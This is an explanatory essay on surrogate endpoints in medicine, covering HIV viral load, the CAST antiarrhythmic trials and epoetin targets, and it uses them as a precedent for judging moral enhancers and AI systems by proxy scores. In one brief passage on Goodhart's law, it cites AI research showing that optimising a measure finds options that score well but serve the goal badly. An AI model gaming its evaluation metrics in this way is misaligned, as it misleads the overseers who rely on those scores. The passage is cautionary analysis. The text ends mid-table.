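# Failed surrogate endpoints in medicine as a precedent for judging moral enhancers and AI systems by proxy scores

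## What surrogate endpoints are and why trials use them

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome patients care about, on the assumption that a treatment that improves the measurement will also improve the outcome. Cholesterol is a surrogate for heart attacks, and the amount of virus in the blood is a surrogate for death from AIDS. Surrogates have brought good drugs to patients years sooner. But several drugs that doctors trusted because they improved a surrogate turned out to raise the death rate. These failures matter outside medicine because other fields now use surrogates too. Psychologists judge drugs that might improve moral behaviour by how volunteers play games for small sums of money, and developers judge AI systems by test scores and user ratings.

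The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health, defines a biomarker as a measured characteristic that indicates a biological process, healthy or diseased, or the body's response to a treatment. The definition excludes any measure of how a person "feels, functions, or survives". Blood pressure is a biomarker, and most people with high blood pressure feel nothing. How a person feels, functions, or survives is the true endpoint in medicine, the outcome people want for its own sake. In this case, it is a life without a stroke. Blood pressure becomes a surrogate endpoint when investigators count a drug as a success if it lowers blood pressure, without waiting to see who has a stroke.

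A good biomarker can be useless as a surrogate endpoint. In a talk summarised by the National Academies, the biostatistician Thomas Fleming pointed out that correlation is enough for detecting a disease or predicting its course, but not for judging a treatment. His example was the CD4 count, the number of immune cells of the type that HIV attacks. Raising a patient's CD4 count does not affect whether the patient transmits the virus, because the count is not part of the mechanism of transmission.

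Blood pressure reduction is the usual example of a validated surrogate endpoint. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) lists it as a surrogate for lower rates of stroke, heart attack and death. Validation generally requires a clear biological mechanism and, in most cases, several randomised trials. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, still checked the link to stroke formally against a systematic review of the trials.

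In a randomised trial, investigators take patients who could all reasonably receive a treatment and randomly assign some to the new drug and others to a placebo or the existing therapy. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average, in age and severity of illness and also in things nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference. Without randomisation, people who take a drug may do better than people who don't only because they were healthier or more careful to begin with. Where they can, investigators also keep patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

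### Why researchers accept a substitute

The number of patients a randomised trial needs, and how long it takes, depend heavily on the endpoint. In an invented example, 5% of a group of patients will have a stroke in the next five years, and a new drug would cut that by a quarter, to 3.75%. Investigators would need to follow about 4,200 patients in each arm for five years to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this benefit at the usual statistical threshold. If the drug also lowers blood pressure by 5 points on average, and patients' readings vary with a standard deviation of 15, a trial that measured blood pressure instead would need only about 140 patients in each arm for the same chance of detecting an effect, and it would produce a result within weeks.

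The gap is so wide because a stroke trial gets most of its information from the few participants who have strokes, while a blood pressure trial gets information from every participant. *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* describes the same problem for infections. Only a fraction of participants have severe outcomes from an acute infection such as COVID-19, and the damage from HIV or hepatitis B builds up over many years, but investigators can measure the virus in everybody. The problem is worse in prevention trials. *From Survival to Significance*, a Duke Clinical Research Institute brief from an expert meeting in October 2025, warns that proving benefit in people who are not yet ill could take decades of follow-up.

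Delay also affects which drugs get developed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours wider use of good surrogates, reports in *Proxy Praxis* (2025) that each extra year of a trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because the patent runs down during the trial. It cites an estimate that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23%. Money has tended to go to cancers that kill quickly, where a trial can count deaths sooner.

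Trials also use surrogates for an ethical reason. Once doctors have effective drugs for high blood pressure, they can't give half the patients in a long trial a placebo and wait for strokes. In such cases, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group considers it proper to judge a new drug of a familiar type by a validated surrogate.

### HIV viral load, a surrogate that worked

Viral load is the concentration of HIV's genetic material, RNA, in a patient's blood plasma. In the early 1990s the FDA would provisionally approve a drug based on changes in viral load or CD4 count, but for full approval it wanted trials that counted deaths and progression to AIDS.

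*A controlled trial of two nucleoside analogues plus indinavir* (AIDS Clinical Trials Group 320 Study Team, 1997) reported one of the last large trials of that kind. All 1,156 patients had damaged immune systems and received two older drugs. Half also received indinavir, one of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. In the two-drug group, 11% of patients developed AIDS or died, compared with 6% in the three-drug group. Deaths alone fell from 3.1% to 1.4%, and changes in viral load paralleled the clinical results. Because deaths were rare, even a trial this large could estimate the effect on mortality only imprecisely. About 26 patients died in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the risk of death ran from 1% to 81%.

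One trial cannot validate a surrogate, since the third drug might have helped in some way unrelated to the virus count. Industry, academic and government scientists therefore pooled data from many trials for an FDA advisory committee in July 1997. The FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) reports that, in more than 5,000 patients, early falls in viral load were associated with a lower risk of progression and death. The relationship held across drug regimens, for high and low starting counts, and for patients with and without earlier treatment. Murray, Elashoff and colleagues (1999), in *The use of plasma HIV RNA as a study endpoint*, reported that even a threefold fall, about the smallest the test could distinguish from its own noise, was associated with reduced risk. Larger and longer falls were associated with even lower risk.

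The committee endorsed a scheme in which a drug could win accelerated approval, which is provisional, by suppressing viral load for about 24 weeks, and full approval by suppressing it for at least 48. Members also asked that CD4 counts move in a consistent direction, so approval would not rest on viral load alone. Viral load did not measure a drug's harms. The FDA had typically seen six months of safety data on 400 to 500 patients before an accelerated approval. A group of about that size gives a reasonable chance of detecting a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred, but it could miss rarer ones.

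By then the old kind of trial, which counted deaths, was becoming impossible anyway, because the drugs worked and investigators could no longer expect enough deaths to compare two good regimens. In *Declining morbidity and mortality among patients*, Palella and colleagues (1998) followed 1,255 people with advanced infection at nine American clinics and found that deaths fell from 29.4 per 100 person-years in 1995 to 8.8 in 1997. This observational result can't by itself separate the effect of the new drugs from other improvements in care, but it agrees with the randomised evidence. The FDA kept viral load as a basis for full approval when it rewrote its guidance in 2015, as RAPS reported in *FDA finalizes HIV drug development guidance*.

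Viral load had an advantage over most biomarkers because the virus causes the disease and the drugs attack the virus. Even so, it predicted patients' outcomes imperfectly. Across 16 randomised trials of the older class of HIV drugs, a tenfold fall in viral load was associated with about half the hazard of AIDS or death. But similar differences in viral load between treatments could come with larger or smaller differences in how many patients progressed.

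Few surrogates have even this much evidence. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis (a pooled study of many trials) linking a treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on patients. Only three had consistently strong links.

### The same substitution outside medicine

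A moral enhancer is a drug or other intervention meant to improve a person's moral motives, judgement or conduct. The best-known argument for developing one comes from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in their book *Unfit for the Future*. They argue that technology has given people the power to make worthwhile life permanently impossible, through weapons of mass destruction or the ruin of the climate. Yet human moral psychology, they say, developed in very different conditions and leaves people with too little concern for strangers and the distant future. Because education and other traditional methods have not corrected this, they think researchers should also look for biomedical methods, which they see as morally no different in principle. They have since stressed that any such treatment would have to work alongside moral education and reform of laws and institutions.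 Critics answer that global problems have economic and political causes that changing individual brains would not address.

Suppose a company tested a moral enhancement drug in a trial. The true endpoint would be whether people who took the drug treated others better over the following years, at home, at work and when nobody was looking. This is slow and expensive to observe, and the worst failures are rare. Experimenters therefore use a laboratory moral score, such as the sum a volunteer entrusts to a stranger in an economic game, a set of answers to moral dilemmas, or a result on an implicit test or a questionnaire. The score is a surrogate for later conduct, as a biomarker is for survival, and researchers can collect it quickly from every participant. Generous players may well be kinder people, but a drug that makes people play more generously would not necessarily make them kinder.

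Moral proxy scores are harder to validate than viral load in one respect. HIV researchers could check viral load against deaths, and nobody disputes what a death is. People disagree about which conduct is morally better, so investigators would have to settle on a true endpoint before they could validate a substitute for it.

AI evaluation relies on proxies in the same way. People judge an AI system before or during its use by tests, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), user ratings and automated grading. They want to know whether the system will serve its users well, without harming them or anyone else, over months of work that no test reproduces. But a benchmark takes only hours to run, and a user can rate an answer in a second, long before finding out whether the advice was good.

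### Goodhart's law and failure without gaming

The problem with such measures is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an example from Hanoi in 1902. French colonial officials who feared plague paid a bounty for dead rats, and later for rats' tails alone. Residents delivered tails by the thousand. People soon noticed live rats without tails in the city, and some residents had started breeding rats for the income. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

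John and colleagues call such episodes proxy failure and explain how they arise in general. A regulator can't observe its goal well enough to act on it directly, so it rewards or selects agents by a proxy. This creates pressure towards failure when agents with more of the proxy do better and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal. The officials wanted people to kill rats, which would produce tails and reduce the population, but breeding rats was an easier way to produce tails and didn't reduce the population. In this account, failure is a matter of degree and isn't inevitable, because other pressures can hold a proxy close to its goal.

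The rat breeders exploited a measure deliberately, but John and colleagues argue that the same failure can occur without anyone intending it. They cite AI research as evidence that a process that searches for the highest score on a measure will eventually find options that score well but serve the goal badly. By "agent" they mean anything subject to selection, conscious or not. A company that screens thousands of compounds and keeps those with the largest effect on a biomarker fits this description.

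In trials, the heart drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the irregular beats that predict sudden death, but more patients died. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group attributes such results to treatments that act by several mechanisms or have off-target effects, meaning effects that don't pass through the surrogate. This can happen with the first compound anyone tries, before anyone competes on the measure. Researchers had seen that patients with fewer irregular beats lived longer, and wrongly inferred that using a drug to reduce the beats would also prolong life.

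This distinction affects the remedy. Officials who suspect gaming can keep the measure secret, change it often or punish cheats, and some of that might have helped in Hanoi. None of it would help with a drug that has an off-target effect, since a molecule acts the same way whether or not anyone has announced the endpoint. The only way to detect the harm is to count the deaths. A trial of a moral enhancer could go wrong by either route, because volunteers can shade their answers on a questionnaire to look good, and a drug can increase how much people give away in a game by making them careless with money.

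## Encainide and flecainide: fewer arrhythmias, more deaths

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, instead of in its natural pacemaker. Patients often don't notice them. By the early 1980s cardiologists knew that survivors with frequent extra beats died more often than survivors without them. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, put the difference at fourfold. Many of these patients died suddenly, when the ventricles fell into a fast or chaotic rhythm that pumps little or no blood. Doctors reasoned that an extra beat could set off the fatal rhythm, and that a drug that suppressed extra beats would prevent these deaths.

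Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats very well, and patients tolerated them better than older drugs. The FDA approved flecainide in 1985, and both drugs were on sale by 1987. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), an editorial, describes their licensed uses. The drugs were approved for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias, such as a sustained run of fast beats from the ventricles. They were also approved for milder arrhythmias that caused symptoms, if the doctor judged the benefit worth the known risk of worsening some patients' rhythms. Neither use covered a heart attack survivor who had extra beats but felt well.

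Doctors treated such patients anyway. In a survey of American cardiologists done before the trial reported its results, a quarter of those approached replied, and about half of these 252 gave antiarrhythmic drugs of some kind to patients like those in the trial. Maloney wrote that the manufacturers marketed encainide and flecainide vigorously, with advertisements that played down the risk of new arrhythmias. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by April 1989.

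Nobody had shown that the drugs prolonged life. Earlier trials of antiarrhythmic drugs had mostly measured heart rhythm. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* reports that a 1983 systematic review found no evidence that such drugs reduced deaths, and that some trials suggesting they were lethal went unpublished for commercial reasons.

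### The design of CAST

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government research agency, funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors reduced deaths. A pilot study of about 500 survivors had confirmed that encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, suppressed the extra beats, and had found no major toxicity, but it was too small to show whether the drugs affected deaths.

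Enrolment began in June 1987. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* lists the entry rules. Patients had to have had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and to average at least six extra ventricular beats an hour on a portable recorder. Their hearts had to pump less strongly than normal, with an ejection fraction (the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat) of at most 55% for patients within 90 days of their heart attack and 40% for the rest. Investigators excluded people whose arrhythmias made them faint or came in long, fast runs, because few doctors would have left those patients on a placebo.

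Before randomisation, every patient went through an open-label phase, in which doctor and patient both knew what the patient was taking. Doctors tried one or more of the three drugs, in random order, until one suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. Patients whose arrhythmia got worse, or who could not tolerate the drugs, did not enter the main trial. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) states that, of the 2,309 patients who had started this phase by March 1989, 1,727 (75%) had their extra beats suppressed and entered the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned each of these patients to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo, without telling patient or doctor which.

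The main trial therefore included only people in whom the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate, the suppression of extra beats. If suppressing extra beats saved lives, the drugs should have reduced deaths in this group.

The statistical plan also favoured detecting benefit over harm. The investigators wanted 4,400 patients, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% fall in sudden deaths, and they chose a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. DeMets and Friedman explain that proving harm was not the trial's purpose, and that a safety board would probably stop the trial before harm reached the usual standard of proof. Cardiologists also considered the risk of drug-induced arrhythmia low, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, a review of the trial's background and interim results. However, *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes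 that safety data from the first half of the 1980s had linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, particularly in patients with underlying heart disease.

CAST's independent safety board changed the trial plan before the first patient enrolled. It asked for stronger evidence to declare a benefit and added a matching boundary for harm, a level of excess deaths at which members would consider stopping the trial. According to DeMets and Friedman, the members did not expect to need the harm boundary.

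### The deaths

The board first saw results in September 1988, with the groups identified only by code, as its members had chosen. Nineteen of 571 patients in one group had died suddenly, against three of 576 in the other. The board judged the numbers too small to act on, did not ask which group was which, and agreed to meet again in six months. Once clinics had reported all the events up to September 1988, the count was 22 against 10.

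By the following January the gap had widened enough for the trial's coordinating centre to alert the sponsor. By April the board knew that the excess deaths were in the drug group, and that month it stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial. At that point, the trial had recorded only about 15% of the sudden deaths its planners had allowed for.

The investigators published final figures in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months:

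| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiac arrest, any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) | 2.4 |
| From arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) | 2.6 |
| From other heart causes | 17 (2.3%) | 5 (0.7%) | 3.3 |
| From causes outside the heart | 3 (0.4%) | 5 (0.7%) | 0.6 |

The relative risk is the percentage on the drug divided by the percentage on placebo. Accounts of CAST usually describe the totals, 63 and 26, as deaths, but these totals include patients whom doctors revived after a cardiac arrest, seven on the drugs and one on placebo. Excluding them leaves 56 deaths on the drugs and 25 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.2. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for either difference. For the totals in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 1.5 to 3.7. For every 21 patients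 who took one of the drugs for ten months, about one more died or had a cardiac arrest than would have on placebo.

The public learned of the result before most doctors did. The sponsor announced the deaths in April 1989, more than three months before a scientific report appeared, and frightened patients telephoned doctors who knew only what the newspapers had reported. Maloney reported that physicians were angry, and that the government agencies thought a separate warning to doctors would have taken months and that patients might have died because of the delay. The FDA and the manufacturers restricted both drugs to life-threatening arrhythmias, and encainide later left the market.

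### Moricizine and the first two weeks

The safety board kept moricizine in the trial. It was pharmacologically different from the other two drugs, few patients had taken it, and the handful of deaths so far slightly favoured it over placebo. In the original open-label phase, every patient took an active drug. More of them seemed to die than the investigators had expected, but without a placebo group nobody could tell whether the drugs were responsible. So in the continuation, CAST-II, the investigators randomised patients to moricizine or a control group for the first two weeks as well.

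In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 in the control group, a relative risk of 5.6. Among patients who went on to the long-term phase, 49 on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest from arrhythmia, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The board stopped CAST-II in July 1991, when the trial's chance of showing a benefit had fallen below one in ten.

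Under the original design, the deaths in the first two weeks would have been left out of the comparison, and moricizine might have appeared to do little good or harm. The results for encainide and flecainide have the same gap. The table above omits any patient those drugs killed during the open-label phase, so CAST may have understated the risk of starting them.

### Why the drugs looked good without a control group

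Besides theory, cardiologists were confident because patients whose arrhythmias were suppressed by a drug lived longer than patients whose arrhythmias persisted. In Sensible Medicine's *Most Important*, David Rind, a hospital resident in 1988, described the practice at his medical centre, where patients' arrhythmias were more dangerous than those in CAST. Cardiologists provoked the arrhythmia in a laboratory, tried one drug after another until something made it harder to provoke, and sent the patient home on that drug. Patients for whom they found such a drug survived much better than patients for whom they found none. Rind asked his seniors how they knew they weren't just identifying patients who would have lived longer anyway.

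The CAST investigators later tested this idea by comparing 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The first group had fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia, with a relative risk of 0.59. This was partly because these patients had healthier hearts to begin with. Fewer had had heart failure or an earlier heart attack, and their hearts pumped more strongly. But the relative risk was still 0.66 after the investigators adjusted for the differences they had measured, so response to the drug was a sign of lower risk regardless of the drug's later effect on the heart.

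Comparing patients whose extra beats were suppressed with patients whose beats were not could hide a lethal drug, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 patients try a drug, which suppresses the extra beats in 600 of them and fails in 400. Without any drug, 3% of the first group and 5% of the second would die within a year, 38 people in all. The drug doubles everyone's risk, so if all of them keep taking it, 6% of the first group and 10% of the second die, 76 people in all. A doctor who compares the two groups sees a 40% lower death rate among patients with suppressed beats and may well credit the drug, although it has killed 38 people. The comparison gives the same 40% whether the drug doubles deaths, halves them or has no effect, provided it changes the risk in both groups by the same proportion.

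The placebo patients in CAST were at low risk. Their first-year death rate was 3.9%, which *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) describes as low compared with earlier studies of heart attack survivors. The interim review also found that they died of arrhythmia about as often as survivors in earlier trials who had no ventricular arrhythmia. Selecting patients who responded to a drug probably contributed to their low risk, although people who join trials are often healthier than average anyway.

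A doctor could not have noticed the harm case by case. If 100 patients like those in CAST took one of the drugs, about eight would die or have a cardiac arrest within ten months, compared with three or four without it. All of them had damaged hearts, so none of these deaths would have seemed strange. Milder side effects would not have alerted the doctor either, since fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and non-fatal arrhythmias were about equally common on the drugs and on placebo.

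Maloney pointed out that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, did improve survival in patients with ventricular arrhythmias after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to the number of extra beats. Ranking heart drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats would have placed encainide and flecainide above beta blockers, even though beta blockers saved lives.

### How the drugs may have killed

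The investigators wrote in their final 1991 results that the mechanism behind the excess deaths was unknown. Researchers have since proposed a plausible explanation, though much of it comes from analyses done after the fact.

Both drugs block sodium channels, the pores that let sodium into a heart cell and so set off its electrical impulse. This makes it harder for a premature beat to start, but it also slows the impulse as it spreads. A slow impulse is more likely to reach tissue that has already recovered, excite it again and keep circling. *Proarrhythmic response to sodium channel blockade* (1991) modelled this trade-off mathematically. A premature beat is dangerous only if it arrives during a short vulnerable interval. In the model, drugs that suppressed premature beats better also lengthened this interval, so the beats that remained were more likely to start a lethal rhythm. If this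 is right, chemists could not have removed the harm and kept the suppression, because both came from blocking sodium channels.

The state of the patient's heart also seems to have mattered. In one analysis of CAST, the drug and placebo groups had serious heart events at the same rate, 21% within a year, but 55 patients on the drugs died of these events, compared with 17 on placebo. The timing of the events suggested ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. On this account, the drugs made attacks of ischaemia more likely to be fatal but no more frequent.

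Experiments in dogs support this. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that flecainide caused arrhythmias during acute ischaemia at the blood levels doctors aim for in patients. In dogs with healed heart attacks, it took a concentration about 20 times higher to cause them. The arrhythmia during acute ischaemia was usually ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can cause sudden death.

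A comparison within CAST also suggests this. Non-Q-wave heart attacks tend to leave more living muscle exposed to further ischaemia than Q-wave attacks do. *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death or cardiac arrest by 8.7 after a non-Q-wave attack and by 1.7 after a Q-wave attack. However, only 1.0% of the non-Q-wave patients on placebo died or had an arrest, so the 8.7 is based on very few events and is very imprecise.

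Arrhythmia does not account for all the extra deaths. Eleven patients on the drugs and three on placebo died of shock after a new heart attack because the heart could no longer pump enough blood. Encainide and flecainide both weaken the heart's contractions, which could make such an attack harder to survive. Moricizine may have caused harm differently, since its excess deaths came in the first two weeks, while the excess deaths with encainide and flecainide continued throughout follow-up. *Time to arrhythmic, ischemic, and heart failure events* (Hallstrom, Anderson and colleagues, 1995) also reports differences between the drugs in an analysis of which kind of event came first.

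Cardiologists still disagree about how far the result extends. Flecainide remains in use for some rhythm disorders, with a warning against giving it to people who have had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that guidelines went too far in applying CAST to kinds of heart disease the trial never studied, such as thickened heart muscle. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that only 19% of CAST patients had had a blocked artery opened with a catheter and another 19% had had bypass surgery, so most were more exposed to ischaemia than similar patients would be now. These are fair objections to treating CAST as proof of harm in everyone with heart disease, but they don't show that the drug is safe in the other groups, because there has been no trial of comparable size measuring deaths in them.

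### How many people died

Popular accounts often give a national death toll for antiarrhythmic drugs, and some put it at about 50,000 Americans a year at the drugs' peak in the late 1980s. Testing Treatments gives "tens of thousands" a year, more than the number of Americans killed in action in the whole Vietnam War.

The figure appears to go back to the journalist Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* (1995), but later accounts turned his two-year total into an annual one. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) reports Moore's claim as more than 50,000 deaths over two years, or about 25,000 a year, from antiarrhythmic drugs in general.

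CAST allows a rough check on the number of deaths due to encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 7.4% of the drug group and 3.4% of the placebo group died, not counting patients whom doctors revived. That is an excess death rate of about 4.9 percentage points a year. If all of the roughly 200,000 users had faced the same added risk as the patients in CAST, the two drugs would have killed about 10,000 people a year. To kill 50,000 a year, the drugs would have had to kill a quarter of their users annually.

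Even 10,000 is probably too high, because many users were unlike the patients in CAST. Doctors often prescribed both drugs for arrhythmias that start in the upper chambers of the heart and for harmless extra beats. If only a quarter of users resembled CAST patients and the rest came to no harm, the drugs would have caused about 2,400 deaths a year. Counting deaths in the first weeks of treatment would raise this estimate by an unknown amount, because CAST did not compare those deaths with placebo.

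Moore's total therefore holds only if other antiarrhythmic drugs were also killing people on a similar scale. CAST-II provides some evidence of this for moricizine, but that drug was still experimental in the United States at the time. CAST did not test the older drugs that most patients took.

Anderson and colleagues looked for the deaths in national statistics. They fitted a straight line to the age-adjusted death rate from coronary disease between 1982 and 1991 and found that the rate did not rise above the line as sales of the new drugs grew. The rate fell from 126 per 100,000 in 1985 to 114 in 1987 and 110 in 1988, the peak years for sales, and to 103 in 1990. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the data easily ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

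This is good evidence against a large new wave of deaths, but weaker evidence about the total number. The same paper found that sales of the broader class of sodium-channel blockers were falling slightly before CAST, so encainide and flecainide were largely replacing older drugs. If those drugs were about as dangerous, the switch would have left the national death rate unchanged, and deaths from the older drugs would already have been part of the trend in 1982. Anderson and colleagues could detect only a change in the number of deaths, so they would have missed deaths that had been occurring at a steady rate for years.

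Encainide and flecainide may well have killed thousands of Americans. Too few people took these two drugs for the toll to have reached 50,000 a year, and nobody has the trial data to make a comparable estimate for the older drugs.

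## Epoetin: higher blood counts, worse outcomes

Encainide and flecainide killed heart attack survivors at ordinary doses. Epoetin, a drug for anaemia, benefits patients at modest doses, but harm appeared when doctors used more of it to raise a blood count to normal.

Healthy kidneys make erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. Failing kidneys make too little of it, so most people with advanced kidney disease become anaemic. Doctors measure anaemia by haematocrit or haemoglobin. Haematocrit is the percentage of the blood's volume that consists of red cells, normally 42 to 52% in men and 37 to 48% in women. Haemoglobin is the protein in those cells that carries oxygen, measured in grams per decilitre of blood (g/dL). The haemoglobin figure is about a third of the haematocrit figure, so a haematocrit of 30% corresponds to roughly 10 g/dL.

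Epoetin is a manufactured version of the hormone erythropoietin. The FDA approved it for kidney patients in 1989, after trials showed that it raised blood counts enough to reduce the need for transfusions. Patients value avoiding transfusions, which can transmit viruses and make it harder to find a matching kidney for a later transplant. A related drug, darbepoetin, was approved in 2001 mainly because it raised haemoglobin about as well as existing treatment did. FDA's *Reassessment of the Risks of Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESAs) Administered for the Treatment* (2007) describes haemoglobin in those trials as "a form of surrogate" for fewer transfusions.

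### Why doctors aimed for normal counts

Many kidney specialists hoped that treating anaemia would also prolong life. Heart disease is the most common cause of death in dialysis patients, and anaemic patients were more likely to develop thickened heart muscle and heart failure. Dialysis patients with higher blood counts also had lower death rates. National figures from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, show 215 deaths a year per 1,000 non-diabetic patients with a haematocrit below 27%, compared with 161 among those between 33 and 36%. Among diabetic patients, the rates were 343 and 235. Small trials suggested that higher counts gave patients more energy and reduced heart thickening.

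In 1995 the average haematocrit in Medicare's dialysis programme was still only 31%. If partly correcting anaemia helped, correcting it fully might help more.

### The trial of normal haematocrit

Besarab and colleagues (1998), in *The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values in Patients*, tested this in 1,233 dialysis patients who had heart failure or poor blood supply to the heart and were already taking epoetin. The investigators randomly assigned 618 to a target haematocrit of 42% and 615 to stay at 30%, and patients and doctors knew the target. Relias Media's *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease Receiving Hemodialysis* reports that patients in the 42% group needed about three times their previous dose to stay at that level.

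The investigators planned to continue for three years but stopped early because of safety concerns. By then, the normal-haematocrit group had had 183 deaths and 19 nonfatal first heart attacks, compared with 150 deaths and 14 nonfatal first heart attacks in the low-haematocrit group. The risk ratio for death or heart attack was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.9.

Coyne (2012), in *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*, compared the article with the trial report filed with the FDA in 1996. The published interval was about 99.9%, much wider than an ordinary 95% interval, because it was adjusted for the investigators' repeated looks at the data. The article did not explain this. An interval that includes 1 usually means that chance could easily explain the difference, but in the final data, which covered 1,265 patients, the ordinary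 95% interval for death or heart attack ran from 1.06 to 1.56. For death alone the risk ratio was 1.27, with an interval from 1.04 to 1.54. Patients with the higher target were also hospitalized more often, and their physical function did not improve.

Coyne argues that fuller publication would have raised concern sooner. The FDA had added the higher death rate to the drug's label in 1996, but specialists who relied on the article could reasonably have thought the question was still open. As late as 2006, investigators in the next large trial described the earlier result as not significant.

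### Why patients with higher counts still lived longer

Within each of Besarab's groups, patients with higher haematocrits were less likely to die, with a 30% lower risk of death for each additional 10 percentage points. Yet raising the target haematocrit by 12 points increased the risk of death by about a quarter. If higher haematocrits had caused the better survival, it should have cut the risk by about a third.

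Both findings can be true because sicker patients respond poorly to epoetin. In a 1998 comment for HDCN, a website for kidney specialists, Peter Bárány pointed out that inflammation, malnutrition and inadequate dialysis make the drug less effective and also raise the risk of death. A low blood count despite treatment is therefore partly a sign of poor health.

CAST showed the same pattern, since patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had healthier hearts to begin with. We can't tell from the association between each patient's blood count and survival whether a higher target raises the risk for everyone in the group.

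### CHOIR and TREAT

Two larger trials studied patients who had kidney disease but were not yet on dialysis. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports one of them, CHOIR, which randomly assigned 1,432 patients at 130 American clinics to a haemoglobin target of 13.5 or 11.3 g/dL. The researchers expected the higher target to reduce deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for heart failure by 25%. Instead, 125 patients (17.5%) in the high-target group had one of these events, compared with 97 (13.5%) in the low-target group. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates, was 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). The safety board stopped the trial in May 2005, when the chance of showing a benefit had fallen below 5%. Quality of life improved about equally in both groups.

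CHOIR had weaknesses. More than a third of the patients left early without having had an event, and a history of high blood pressure or bypass surgery was somewhat more common in the high-target group. None of the four kinds of event, taken on its own, differed significantly between the groups. A smaller European trial called CREATE, published at the same time, recorded 58 cardiovascular events with a normal target and 47 with a lower one, a difference that could be due to chance. CREATE's normal-target patients reported better general health and physical function but started dialysis sooner (Teehan and Benz, 2011, *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*).

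TREAT was larger than CHOIR and CREATE combined, and it used a placebo. Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues (2009), in *A trial of darbepoetin alfa in type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease*, assigned 2,012 patients with diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia to darbepoetin with a haemoglobin target of about 13 g/dL. Another 2,026 received a placebo, and were given darbepoetin as a rescue treatment if their haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL. Nearly half of the placebo group received at least one dose of darbepoetin, so TREAT compared higher and lower use of the drug.

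Similar numbers of patients died or had a cardiovascular event, 632 on darbepoetin and 602 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.05, interval 0.94 to 1.17). But 101 patients on darbepoetin had a stroke, compared with 53 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.92, interval 1.38 to 2.68). The drug did reduce the need for transfusions, as the FDA had approved it to do. On darbepoetin, 297 patients needed one, compared with 496 on placebo. For every four patients who avoided a transfusion, about one additional patient had a stroke. Patients on darbepoetin reported only a modest improvement in fatigue.

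### Which harms are firmly established

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2012), in *Hemoglobin Targets for Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Anemia*, pooled 24 randomised trials with 10,361 patients. Not every trial reported every outcome.

| Outcome | Trials | Patients | Relative risk, high against low target (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 4 | 6,792 | 1.73 (1.31 to 2.29) |
| High blood pressure | 9 | 6,756 | 1.40 (1.11 to 1.75) |
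| Death from any cause | 18 | 9,859 | 1.10 (1.00 to 1.21) |
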